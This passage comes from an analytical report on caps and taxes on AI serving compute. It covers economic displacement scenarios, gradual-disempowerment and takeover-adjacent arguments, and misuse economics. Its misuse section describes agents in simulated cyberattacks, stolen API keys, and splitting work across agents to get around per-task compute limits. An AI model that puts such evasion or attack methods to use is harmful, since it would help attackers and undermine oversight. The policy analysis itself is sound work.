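*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper in September. Its model covers the American economy until 2030 and divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers (managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff) make up 62 percent of the total, and AI can do some of their tasks. Everyone else, such as electricians and cooks, does work that AI does not directly affect in this period.

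In the model, AI can affect a share m of the economy's tasks, and people use it for a share d of those tasks, so m × d is the share of work done with AI. Using AI cuts the cost of a task by a, measured on a logarithmic scale. Because labor earns 60 percent of income, productivity across the economy rises by about 0.6 × m × d × a. In the middle scenario, that is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 percent. GDP rises by more because businesses also invest in more equipment.

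AI sometimes helps a worker do a task and sometimes does it alone. When it works alone, the money that used to pay a worker goes to the owners of capital, and employers need fewer cognitive workers. Wages adjust too slowly to keep all of them employed, so some lose their jobs and have to look elsewhere. Most new openings are in occupations outside cognitive work. A cognitive worker's search there is 17 percent as effective as that of someone with experience in those occupations in the mildest scenario, and 4 percent in the most extreme.

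Korinek and colleagues run the model on three sets of assumptions and do not say how likely each is.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (m) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI (d) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain per use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of uses that replace a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
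| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Without AI, growth would be 2 percent and unemployment 3.8 percent. The modest scenario barely differs from that. In the substantial scenario, the number of cognitive jobs falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years. Since more than 7 percent of cognitive workers normally leave their jobs each year, employers could make most of those cuts without layoffs. In the extreme scenario, the number falls by 21.5 percent, nearly all of it after 2027, which is too fast for employers to make the cuts through ordinary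 departures alone.

The unemployment figures depend on how quickly wages fall. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent below their level without AI, and 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages hardly moved, 24 percent would be unemployed. The average wage also depends on the supply of capital. If investors respond weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9.2 percent lower than without AI, instead of 9.7 percent higher. The model leaves out recessions caused by falling demand, which could make unemployment worse, and rapid progress in robotics.

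### What a slowdown would save and forgo

If a serving limit moved the economy from the extreme path to the substantial one, unemployment in 2030 would be 4.6 percent instead of 11.9 percent. In a labor force of about 170 million, 12 million fewer people would be out of work. GDP would be 18 percent lower. The American economy produced about $29 trillion in 2024, so the difference would be nearly $8 trillion a year in 2024 dollars, or more than $600,000 for each person spared unemployment.

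Owners of capital would bear all of that cost. Workers as a group would earn slightly more, because total labor income is 1.4 percent above its no-AI level in the substantial scenario and only 0.5 percent above it in the extreme one. Cognitive workers would avoid a large pay cut, but electricians and cooks would give up most of a 34 percent raise.

A government could instead let AI spread and compensate the people who lose income. Korinek and colleagues calculate that in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level and leave everyone else more than 20 percent better off. The transfer would be about as large as Social Security and Medicare combined, and Korinek and colleagues know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology. People who doubt that a government would make such transfers, or who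 value having a job for more than the income, have a stronger reason to prefer a slowdown.

Compensation is also less affordable if AI replaces many workers without making their tasks much cheaper. In one such case, which combines the substantial scenario's pace with the extreme scenario's disruption and scarce capital, GDP rises by 7.2 percent, and protecting cognitive workers' income would take 84 percent of that gain.

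That case also points to a problem with comparing the two scenarios. The extreme one is faster, but it also assumes that AI replaces workers more often, creates no new tasks for them and leaves them with a harder search. A serving limit might change the pace without changing any of those conditions. The equations in the model make it possible to separate the two effects. The share of all workers who must move from cognitive to other occupations is

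0.376 × mdb ÷ (1 − mdb), where b = 1 − ρψ − (1 − ψ)e^(−a/2).

In this formula, b is the labor that each use of AI frees up, 0.376 is the share of workers in other occupations, ψ is the share of AI uses that replace a worker, and ρ is the number of new tasks per automated task. The table below applies the formula to several combinations of assumptions. Every row except the substantial scenario's uses the extreme scenario's values for ψ and ρ.

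| Path to 2030 | m | d | a | Workers who must move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scenario | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 14.6% |
| Extreme disruption at the substantial pace | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 4.7% |
| Substantial scenario | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 3.0% |
| Training cap only | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 7.5% |
| Training cap and half as much use | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 3.4% |

Slowing automation accounts for most of the difference between the extreme and substantial scenarios. But unemployment would fall by less than the number of job moves, because workers would still face the harder job search of the extreme scenario.

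The last two rows are a rough guide to what a serving limit would add to a training cap. They assume that a training cap stops each use of AI from becoming more productive than in mid-2026, but that people keep finding new tasks for existing models. The training cap then cuts the number of workers who must move by about half, and a serving limit that halved the use of AI would roughly halve the remainder. If people found no new tasks, m would stay at its 2026 level of 0.14, only 3.1 percent of workers would have to move with a training cap alone, and the serving limit would reduce that to 1.5 percent. A strict training cap could therefore leave fairly little displacement for a serving limit to prevent, although it would do so by giving up the extra output of better models.

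A cap on serving compute would have to be very tight to halve the use of AI at work, because companies would probably cut recommendation systems first and efficiency gains would let them do more with the same compute each year.

### The evidence so far

AI has not yet displaced many workers. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff review of the evidence, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find small and somewhat mixed effects on the labor market, with some signs of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. The effect on productivity also appears small, and the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Data center investment, by contrast, has been large enough to push up inflation. They finished most of the analysis in June 2026 and think that most of the transition is still to come.

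In a survey of executives, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that many companies use AI, but not intensively, and that measured productivity gains are smaller than the gains executives perceive. Their paper, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, reports that these gains seem to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, the use of AI most likely to eliminate jobs. The economist Alex Imas is more confident that AI has begun to raise productivity, citing a large upward revision in the national figures in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*

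Small effects in 2026 are consistent with all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios. They estimate that in the middle of that year AI could affect 14 percent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. In the extreme scenario, that share reaches 30 percent by 2030. Limiting serving now to protect jobs would reduce output before there was much harm to prevent, but a government that waited for clear evidence might have only a year or two to act. That favors preparing a limit in advance and tying it to measures of job displacement.

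### A tax that rises with capability

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), Felipe Calero proposes a tax on AI deployment to prevent mass unemployment. The rate would rise with the capability of the model. To reduce the risk of catastrophe, he would cap and tax the compute that companies use for research and development. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have the tools ready.

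The argument for taxing AI use to protect jobs is that unemployment depends on how widely companies use AI. Cheap, simple models mostly help people work, but very capable ones may be able to replace workers. A tax that rises with capability would spare ordinary assistants and slow the spread of the systems most likely to eliminate jobs. It would also raise money when wage tax revenue might be falling.

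Calero rejects a flat tax on every token because it would raise the price of both a writing assistant and an agent that replaces a whole department. He also considers it a poor way to prevent catastrophes, which he expects to come from more capable models rather than wider use of existing ones. He thinks a halt to data-center construction would be even less precise, because it would restrict research, everyday services, and specialized scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It would also slow the spread of weaker AI, and that spread gives institutions a chance to adapt before stronger AI arrives.

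The proposal assumes that more capable models replace more workers, and Calero would check this against the data. If displacement instead followed total AI use, he would switch to a flat tax. If even very capable models displaced no workers, he would have no tax.

He has two doubts about his own plan. One is that nobody has a good way to rank models by capability for tax purposes. The compute used for each query is easy to count, but a weak model can use more of it than a strong one. The other is that companies will switch to open-weight models on their own machines if a taxed service costs much more than an equally good open model. According to Carollo and colleagues, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI choose open models, but use of these models is rising rapidly on some platforms popular with heavy users. A high tax would speed up that increase.

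This second problem could be serious, because a tax might have to be very high to save jobs. Suppose a programmer earns $50 an hour and tokens cost $10 per million. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which would cost $1 to $10. A 10 percent tax would add at most a dollar. To raise the AI's cost to $50, the tax would have to be between $40 and $490 per million tokens. Real companies also pay for supervision and for reorganizing their work, so a lower tax would change some decisions. Still, the modest rates in the robot papers would probably do little to slow automation when AI is so much cheaper than the people it replaces.

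### Caps or taxes

A serving cap avoids some of these difficulties. It applies to chips regardless of which model they run, so a company cannot avoid it by switching to an open-weight model in the same data center, though small private clusters could still escape it. The government also does not need to guess how buyers will respond to a price. But a cap has its own weaknesses, and the choice between the two depends partly on what kind of harm the government wants to prevent.

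Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) set out the standard argument about when to use a tax and when to use a cap. A regulator who knew exactly how much an activity was worth to everyone could get the same result from either, but in practice the regulator has to guess. If demand is higher than expected, a tax lets too much of the activity go ahead, while a cap blocks some that was worth having. Weitzman showed that a cap is better when the harm from each additional unit rises more steeply than the cost of cutting back, and a tax is better in the opposite case.

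Suppose a government expects a tax to hold serving to 100 units, but demand is stronger than expected and companies use 130. If each unit puts about the same number of people out of work, the tax still works, because the extra units are worth more to the companies than the harm they cause. But if society loses control of AI at 110 units, the tax has failed. Calero therefore prefers caps against catastrophic risks and taxes against unemployment, which grows more smoothly with use.

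The displacement example at the start of this section supports Calero on unemployment, at least at first. If the time needed to find a job stays constant, five times as many lost jobs produce five times as much unemployment. If searches take longer as more people look for work, harm rises faster than job losses, which strengthens the case for a cap. This effect could matter in something like the extreme scenario, but it would not create a sharp threshold for a government to aim for.

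Calero also lists practical differences between a tax and a cap. A tax lets the most valuable uses continue and gives companies a predictable cost, but it slows them less as they become willing to pay more. A cap is easier to monitor because inspectors can count chips, but setting it too low could do enormous damage to the industry. Tradable permits would combine a fixed total with a market price. Calero doubts they would work as well for AI as for carbon, because every ton of carbon does the same harm, while the harm from a FLOP depends on its use.

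### Replacement and assistance

A general serving cap has the same defect that Calero sees in a flat token tax. It limits total computation and leaves the market to determine which uses are given up. A cap makes all AI technologies that need serving compute more expensive, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's formula would tax those that lower struggling workers' wages and subsidize those that raise them.

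A cap on serving compute would cut more from whichever use of AI is worth less per token, replacing workers or assisting them. If a worker earns $50 an hour, an assistant that makes the worker 35 percent more productive is worth $17.50 an hour. If the assistant uses 100,000 tokens an hour, the employer would pay up to $175 per million tokens. An agent that replaces the worker and uses a million tokens an hour is worth $50 per million, so the cap would push out the agent first. But if the agent needs 100,000 tokens an hour, it is worth $500 per million, and the cap would push out the assistant first. Both rates of token use are within Epoch AI's range for GPT-5. As agents become more efficient, a cap that once protected jobs could start to favor replacing people.

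A regulator could try to exempt assistance, but would then have to examine how people use AI. Some companies already collect this kind of information. Korinek and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which about half of the conversations in its chat service looked like automation, meaning that the user handed over a task for the model to complete. The share was about three-quarters among businesses connecting to the models through software. These figures don't measure job losses.

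AI that assists workers can also eliminate jobs, so even perfect records of its use would not show its effect on employment. If every employee produces 35 percent more, a company that cannot sell more needs 26 percent fewer employees. But if lower prices bring in enough new customers, the company may hire. Korinek and colleagues assume that demand for a task grows enough to absorb half of the labor that AI assistance saves, and that the other half has to move elsewhere.

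## Gradual loss of human influence

People who lose their jobs to AI may also lose influence over the companies and governments that used to need their work. This loss could last much longer than a spell of unemployment, and replacing people's wages with benefits would not undo it. A limit on AI serving compute might slow the loss by keeping human work valuable for longer. How well that would work depends on why institutions act in people's interests.

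### Why institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to take over. People influence institutions openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than elections or boycotts, and that it is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it. AI could end this dependence by doing the work better or more cheaply.

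In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to labor. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people get it by working. If AI does the work, the money goes elsewhere, and companies produce for whoever has it. Nobody has to plan this, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to faster rivals, and investors prefer companies that can add workers by renting more chips. People might stay rich while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

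Culture has also depended on people, because ideas needed human minds to spread. A belief that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. Now AI can write, select and pass on ideas, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that harmful ones could thrive without that check. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

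A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and that possibility restrains even dictators, but an automated force might never refuse. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI for advice and for drafting and carrying out laws.

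Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to lobby governments and sway public opinion. Attempts to fix one problem can also make another worse. If a government supports people who no longer earn wages, they come to depend on the state without it depending on them.

### The intelligence curse

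*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this future to the "resource curse". Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies, partly because their rulers can get rich without a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to give companies and governments a similar source of income. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then replace one layer of management after another. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a shift toward the oil states' pattern as a sign that the curse had begun.

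Their own examples show that the resource curse is not inevitable. They cite the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Norway, already a stable democracy when it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

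Drago and Laine think AI will be harder to cope with than oil. Oil states still need people to run their ministries and armies, and they have a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. Neither would be true of a state with AI that could do all human work. The comparison with oil supports the claim that rulers' incentives would get worse, but it can't show how a government that needed almost nobody would behave, because no such government has ever existed.

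### Who would lose influence?

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that everyone would lose influence. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, their profits go to the people who own them. If they do earn wages, people can tax them. Most people might lose influence, but a small group of owners, executives and officials would keep theirs, and honest AI advisers could warn them of any danger and help them cooperate. He guesses that well-behaved AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

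Defenders of the thesis reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can live on wages, but they couldn't if AI had replaced human labor. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Formal authority may be no safer, since the British government still acts in the name of a monarch who has almost no say. Critics answer that kings gave up their powers under the threat of revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a slow and unnoticed loss.

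On culture, Davidson expects people to reject ideas that visibly hurt those who adopt them, as long as people have most of the money. The reply is that culture also shapes what people want to buy. Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because well-intentioned AI might govern more wisely than people. Evidence could not settle that disagreement, since some people value self-government for its own sake.

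Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond. He expects millions of superintelligent AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, to work on any remaining flaws in AI's goals while the process unfolds. A serving cap would reduce that workforce, so on his view it could prolong the problem. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful, because the process could weaken the elections, public debate and regulators that people would use to correct it. In the strongest version of the scenario Davidson can construct, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, competition rewards slightly untrustworthy AI, and people adopt beliefs that excuse it. He finds this more convincing than he expected.

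*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A binding limit on training or serving would interrupt that progress, so forecasts that assume no such limit are not evidence that one would fail.

The most important disagreement for serving limits is whether people as a whole lose influence to AI or most people lose influence to a small elite. In the first case, the total amount of AI matters. In the second, who controls the AI matters more, and a limit could make things worse.

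### Who proposes a cap as the remedy?

Neither *Gradual Disempowerment* nor *The Intelligence Curse* proposes a cap on serving compute. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP and of major corporate decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets, taxing revenue from AI and making democracies faster and more representative. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who accepts their argument, agrees in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that there is no good proposal and finds all the known options horrible.

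Drago and Laine propose spreading AI more widely. They want governments to fund defenses against AI-assisted attacks and accidents, developers to build tools that make people more productive, and reformers to bring institutions closer to the public. They oppose pauses and lockdowns because these give a few officials power over a technology that everyone will need. A serving cap conflicts directly with their proposal for productivity tools, since serving hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute.

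David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who coauthored *Gradual Disempowerment*, founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has suggested that ending production of advanced AI chips would be the most robust way to stop the race to superintelligence. In an April 2026 blog post, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, he goes further, calling for an international agreement to get rid of the chips and the factories that make them.

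Krueger thinks this is feasible because the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC leads in making advanced chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Most AI chips are in data centers, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling. Governments could compensate the companies and pay a premium for any missing chips that people handed in. Krueger argues that this would avoid a choice between mass surveillance and letting terrorists use dangerous AI. The approach would become less effective as chips and open-weight models spread.

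His post argues from the dangers of superintelligence, terrorism and war, and does not mention gradual disempowerment. Removing nearly all AI chips would certainly stop AI from replacing people, but that is little evidence about the effects of a cap that leaves millions of chips running. The serving ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* provides no evidence either, because it applies to each system separately and would let total serving compute keep growing.

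*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the process as a chain in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need. The paper places most risk management late in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people. A training cap acts on the first step and a serving cap on the second. A strict training cap might provide most of the risk reduction, because the thesis depends on AI that can replace people in nearly every role. A serving cap would then add protection only where existing models can already replace people.

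### Can scarce compute protect wages?

The best economic argument for a serving cap comes from a model in Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*. Restrepo assumes that, with enough compute, AI can do every kind of work. Companies will then not pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same job:

wage ceiling = price of compute × compute needed to do the work

If AI needs 10 H100-hours to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work and renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage is $20 an hour. A cap that doubled the rental price would raise the ceiling to $40. In the long run, AI does some of every kind of work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy. People might still do other work without AI, such as hospitality or crafts, but it would pay less than the ceiling, because otherwise companies would automate it too.

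A cap could also preserve labor's share of income. Let Q be the total amount of compute, and H the amount needed to do all the work that people can do. Labor's share is then at most

H ÷ (Q + H).

Restrepo assumes that Q grows without limit, so labor's share of income falls to zero. A permanent cap would keep the share above zero. If Q is nine times H, labor gets at most 10 percent of income, and halving Q would raise that maximum to 18 percent.

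The effect on wages is less certain. Once AI does all the essential work in Restrepo's model, each additional chip adds the same amount to output, however many chips there are. Halving the number of chips then leaves their price unchanged, and the ceiling on the bookkeeper's wage stays at $20. The price rises only if the cap is tight enough to make some essential work too expensive to automate. Restrepo also proves in an appendix that reducing compute never raises total wages. A reduction can lower the total even as some people's pay goes up.

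A small example shows why. An economy has 20 bookkeepers and 100 nurses, and its hourly output in dollars is 80 × √(hours of bookkeeping × hours of nursing). AI uses 10 H100-hours to do an hour of bookkeeping and 50 to do an hour of nursing, which makes it too expensive for nursing. A cap then removes 79 percent of the chips.

| Per hour | No cap | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in use | 3,800 | 800 |
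| Price of an H100-hour | $2 | $4 |
| Bookkeeper's wage | $20 | $40 |
| Nurse's wage | $80 | $40 |
| Total wages | $8,400 | $4,800 |
| Total output | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Labor's share of output | 52.5% | 60% |

The bookkeepers' pay doubles, but the nurses lose more in total, because cheap bookkeeping had made their work more valuable. Workers as a group get a larger share of a much smaller economy. That might be a good exchange for someone worried about relative disempowerment, since bargaining power may depend more on people's share of income than on how much they earn. But it is a bad way to keep food affordable, unless AI businesses are bidding up the price of land and energy. Restrepo's result on wages leaves out that possibility because it assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A cap on chips would also restrain AI's demand for electricity.

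More efficient AI would weaken this protection too. If the compute AI needs for the same work falls by two-thirds each year, a labor share of 10 percent drops below 4 percent within a year, even with no new chips. Restrepo assumes that efficiency gains eventually stop, in which case a permanent cap would preserve some share for labor, but perhaps a very small one.

A regulator would also struggle to choose the right level for a cap. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 FLOP/s. At the lower figure, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could match only 2 million brains, so people would still supply almost all the work even without a cap. But at the 10^13 FLOP/s per agent assumed earlier for estimating the AI population, and 30 percent utilization, the same chips could run 600 million agents. Agents that can do only some human jobs are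 not equivalent to brains, but a 300-fold difference still gives a regulator very little basis for setting a cap.

### Important decisions need little compute

A cap on total compute restricts work that needs many agents, such as replacing millions of office workers, but much of the human influence that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing depends on decisions that need far fewer agents. Even a severe cap would not keep human judges in their jobs, for example. If a country's courts had AI decide 10 million cases a year, using a million tokens on each, the one million H100-equivalents in the earlier example could do the year's work in under two hours at 1.5 billion tokens per second.

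The same is true of much of culture. Writing 20,000 tokens of new text, roughly an hour's reading, for each of 300 million people every day would take about 5 percent of the chips' output. A cap might hold back personalized video, which needs much more computation, but it would hardly limit written propaganda or chatbot companions.

Rules about particular decisions would address these problems more directly. A law could require a human judge to decide every case, or forbid AI systems to own companies. Such rules are harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because an official who approves everything the AI recommends may still appear to be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more valuable the forbidden uses of AI are, the harder companies will try to evade the rules. A cap could help by making it expensive to automate a whole ministry, though a government could give the chips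 to its own ministries.

### Who would get the scarce compute?

If owners sell scarce compute to the highest bidder, large companies and governments will be able to outbid most citizens. The effect would be small for everyday assistants. When one H100 runs 30 agents, doubling its price from $2 to $4 an hour raises the cost of each agent from about 7 cents an hour to 13. But if the best results require 10 H100s per agent, the same doubling raises the cost from $20 to $40 an hour, and many people will have to use weaker AI than the companies they deal with use. Someone in a dispute with a bank or a government might then face its best AI without being able to afford anything comparable.

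Drago and Laine cite the precedent of bronze weapons, which were effective but so scarce that a small elite of chariot warriors could dominate everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and economic inequality fell. A serving cap would make compute scarcer, and so more like bronze. Drago and Laine also think that spreading AI widely would make it harder for a rogue system to take over, unless that system could improve itself extremely quickly. But they accept that limiting the AI of totalitarian states would reduce the concentration of power.

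The effect on human influence depends largely on how the government allocates the compute. If it gives permits to existing AI companies for free, it protects them from new competitors. If it exempts its own army and police, it can use AI to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse its orders, while limiting everyone else's compute. It could also give each citizen an equal share of the permits to use or rent out. Restrepo similarly suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it. Owning permits would give citizens an asset that AI companies need, which is better protection than a welfare payment, but they would still rely on the state to enforce their rights.

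### What a delay could achieve

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, though possibly useful ones on the way to something better. A temporary cap would not remove companies' incentives to replace people, and they would resume doing so when it ended. Norway shows how the time could still be valuable. It had a working democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and Drago and Laine doubt that most countries could build such institutions quickly. A cap that gave governments ten years to strengthen courts, spread ownership of AI and write rules for its use in public office might have a lasting effect. If governments did not use the time, people would probably lose the same influence later.

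A cap would have less benefit if people expected it to end. Kulveit and colleagues note that students and employers stop investing in skills once they expect AI to take over the work, which can be years before it does. If people knew a cap would end in five years, few would start seven years of training for a job that AI could already do.

In Restrepo's model, companies automate work gradually when compute is scarce, as they acquire more chips, and wages change smoothly. When compute is plentiful, they automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some wages drop suddenly. A serving cap could therefore soften the transition. But if training continued under the cap, AI would become able to do more and more jobs that companies could not yet afford to automate. Lifting the cap all at once would let companies automate many of those jobs at the same time, so raising it slowly on a schedule would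 be safer than keeping it fixed until an end date.

A country acting alone would also have to accept becoming poorer than its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

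## Misuse at scale

A serving limit might reduce deliberate harm as well as gradual disempowerment, which would come mostly from lawful uses of AI, because criminals, propagandists and spies need computing power too. It would help more against harms that take many tokens. A fraudster who has to contact thousands of people to find one victim must keep paying for output, but a person seeking help with a biological weapon may need only one good answer.

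Under a training cap, both could still use the models that already exist, and a serving limit might reduce that danger.

### Many attempts or one success

Misuse is volume-limited when its harm grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text or code that models produce. Mass fraud is the clearest case, since twice as many convincing messages can reach about twice as many victims. Influence campaigns and indiscriminate cyberattacks may work the same way. In single-success misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a particular power grid, one correct result is enough to cause most of the harm, and further output adds little.

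Misuse can succeed with very few tokens. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a customer who used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Anthropic does not allege that the scientists it investigated meant harm, but such research can help make a virus more dangerous as well as less. At 50 tokens per second, an hour's output is 180,000 tokens. That would cost $1.80 at $10 per million, and no plausible cap would raise the price enough to make it unaffordable for that customer.

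Inference scaling makes it harder to prevent misuse that only has to succeed once. Ord points out that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can make up for a weaker model by using more compute on each task. This makes more models good enough for the purpose, including some that a training cap would allow. Inference scaling has the opposite effect on large operations, because someone who steals a model still has to pay for the chips to run it at scale, which makes the theft worth less.

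### Who stops when tokens cost more

A cap makes compute scarce, so its owners can charge more for tokens, and the customers who gain least from each token stop buying first. An operation that wants to make money can afford to pay up to

highest token price = (expected income − other costs) ÷ tokens used.

Suppose tokens cost $1 per million. A spam operation contacts a million people, uses 10,000 tokens on each, and gets $200 from each of 100 victims. An extortion group uses the same number of tokens to attack companies and has a 10 percent chance of collecting $1.5 million. That amount is the low end of what one group in Anthropic's report sought for stolen data, and the other figures are illustrative.

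| | Spam operation | Extortion group |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Expected income | $20,000 | $150,000 |
| Cost of tokens | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Other costs | $8,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected profit | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Expected profit if the token price doubles | −$8,000 | $90,000 |
| Highest token price it can afford, per million | $1.20 | $11 |

A price rise of just over 20 percent ends the spam operation, while the extortion group can pay eleven times the original price. A spy agency might pay even more, because it doesn't need to make a profit.

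According to Anthropic, AI reduces the skill and labor that each attack takes but leaves the potential payoff about the same, so criminals can now profit from targets that used to be barely worth attacking. Raising token prices would make some of those targets unprofitable, though perhaps not for long. If a cap doubled the price of compute and efficiency kept improving threefold a year, a spam operation that the cap had made unprofitable would be profitable again in about six months.

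Some attackers don't pay for their tokens. One French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only paying customers' stolen API keys, which are passwords that let software use a model. Members of the extortion group ShinyHunters switched to a victim's keys after breaking in. Using a stolen key still has a cost, because the thief could have sold it instead. But a cap that made tokens more expensive would also make keys more attractive to steal.

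### What more compute buys an attacker

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular published tests in which they gave AI agents much larger budgets than usual for simulated cyberattacks, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's case. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. For about 8 percent of the tasks, agents succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the 50-million-token budget cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

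This pattern helps explain why a higher price would affect broad and focused attackers differently. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the price of tokens doubles, a focused attacker who could afford 50 million tokens for one target can now buy only 25 million, and the chance of success falls from 30 percent to about 25. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which first falls as each attempt gets a larger budget and then rises as agents waste tokens on hopeless attempts. A broad attacker, who has more possible targets than money to attack them, would stop each attempt near the point where the cost per success is lowest, so half as many tokens would mean half as many attempts and half as many successes.

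A limit on compute per task would do more against a focused attacker. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a task's length by the time it takes a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. No model finished a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens. But a strict limit would also interrupt programmers on long projects, and an attacker could evade it by having one agent save its notes for the next.

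Extra compute helped less on a test of health questions, where an agent can't easily check its own answers. All the models stopped improving well within their usual budgets. Biological experiments give slow and noisy feedback, so using more tokens may help less in biology than in hacking. That would weaken Ord's concern about biological weapons, but AISI did not test whether biology and hacking differ in this way.

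Tokens are also cheap compared with the labor they replace. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt on the corporate network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost $1,000 at $50 an hour. The price of tokens would have to rise nearly twelvefold to make the expert cheaper, or by less if the agent needed several attempts. AISI's networks had no defenders watching for intruders, so real attacks would probably take more attempts.

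### What companies have caught

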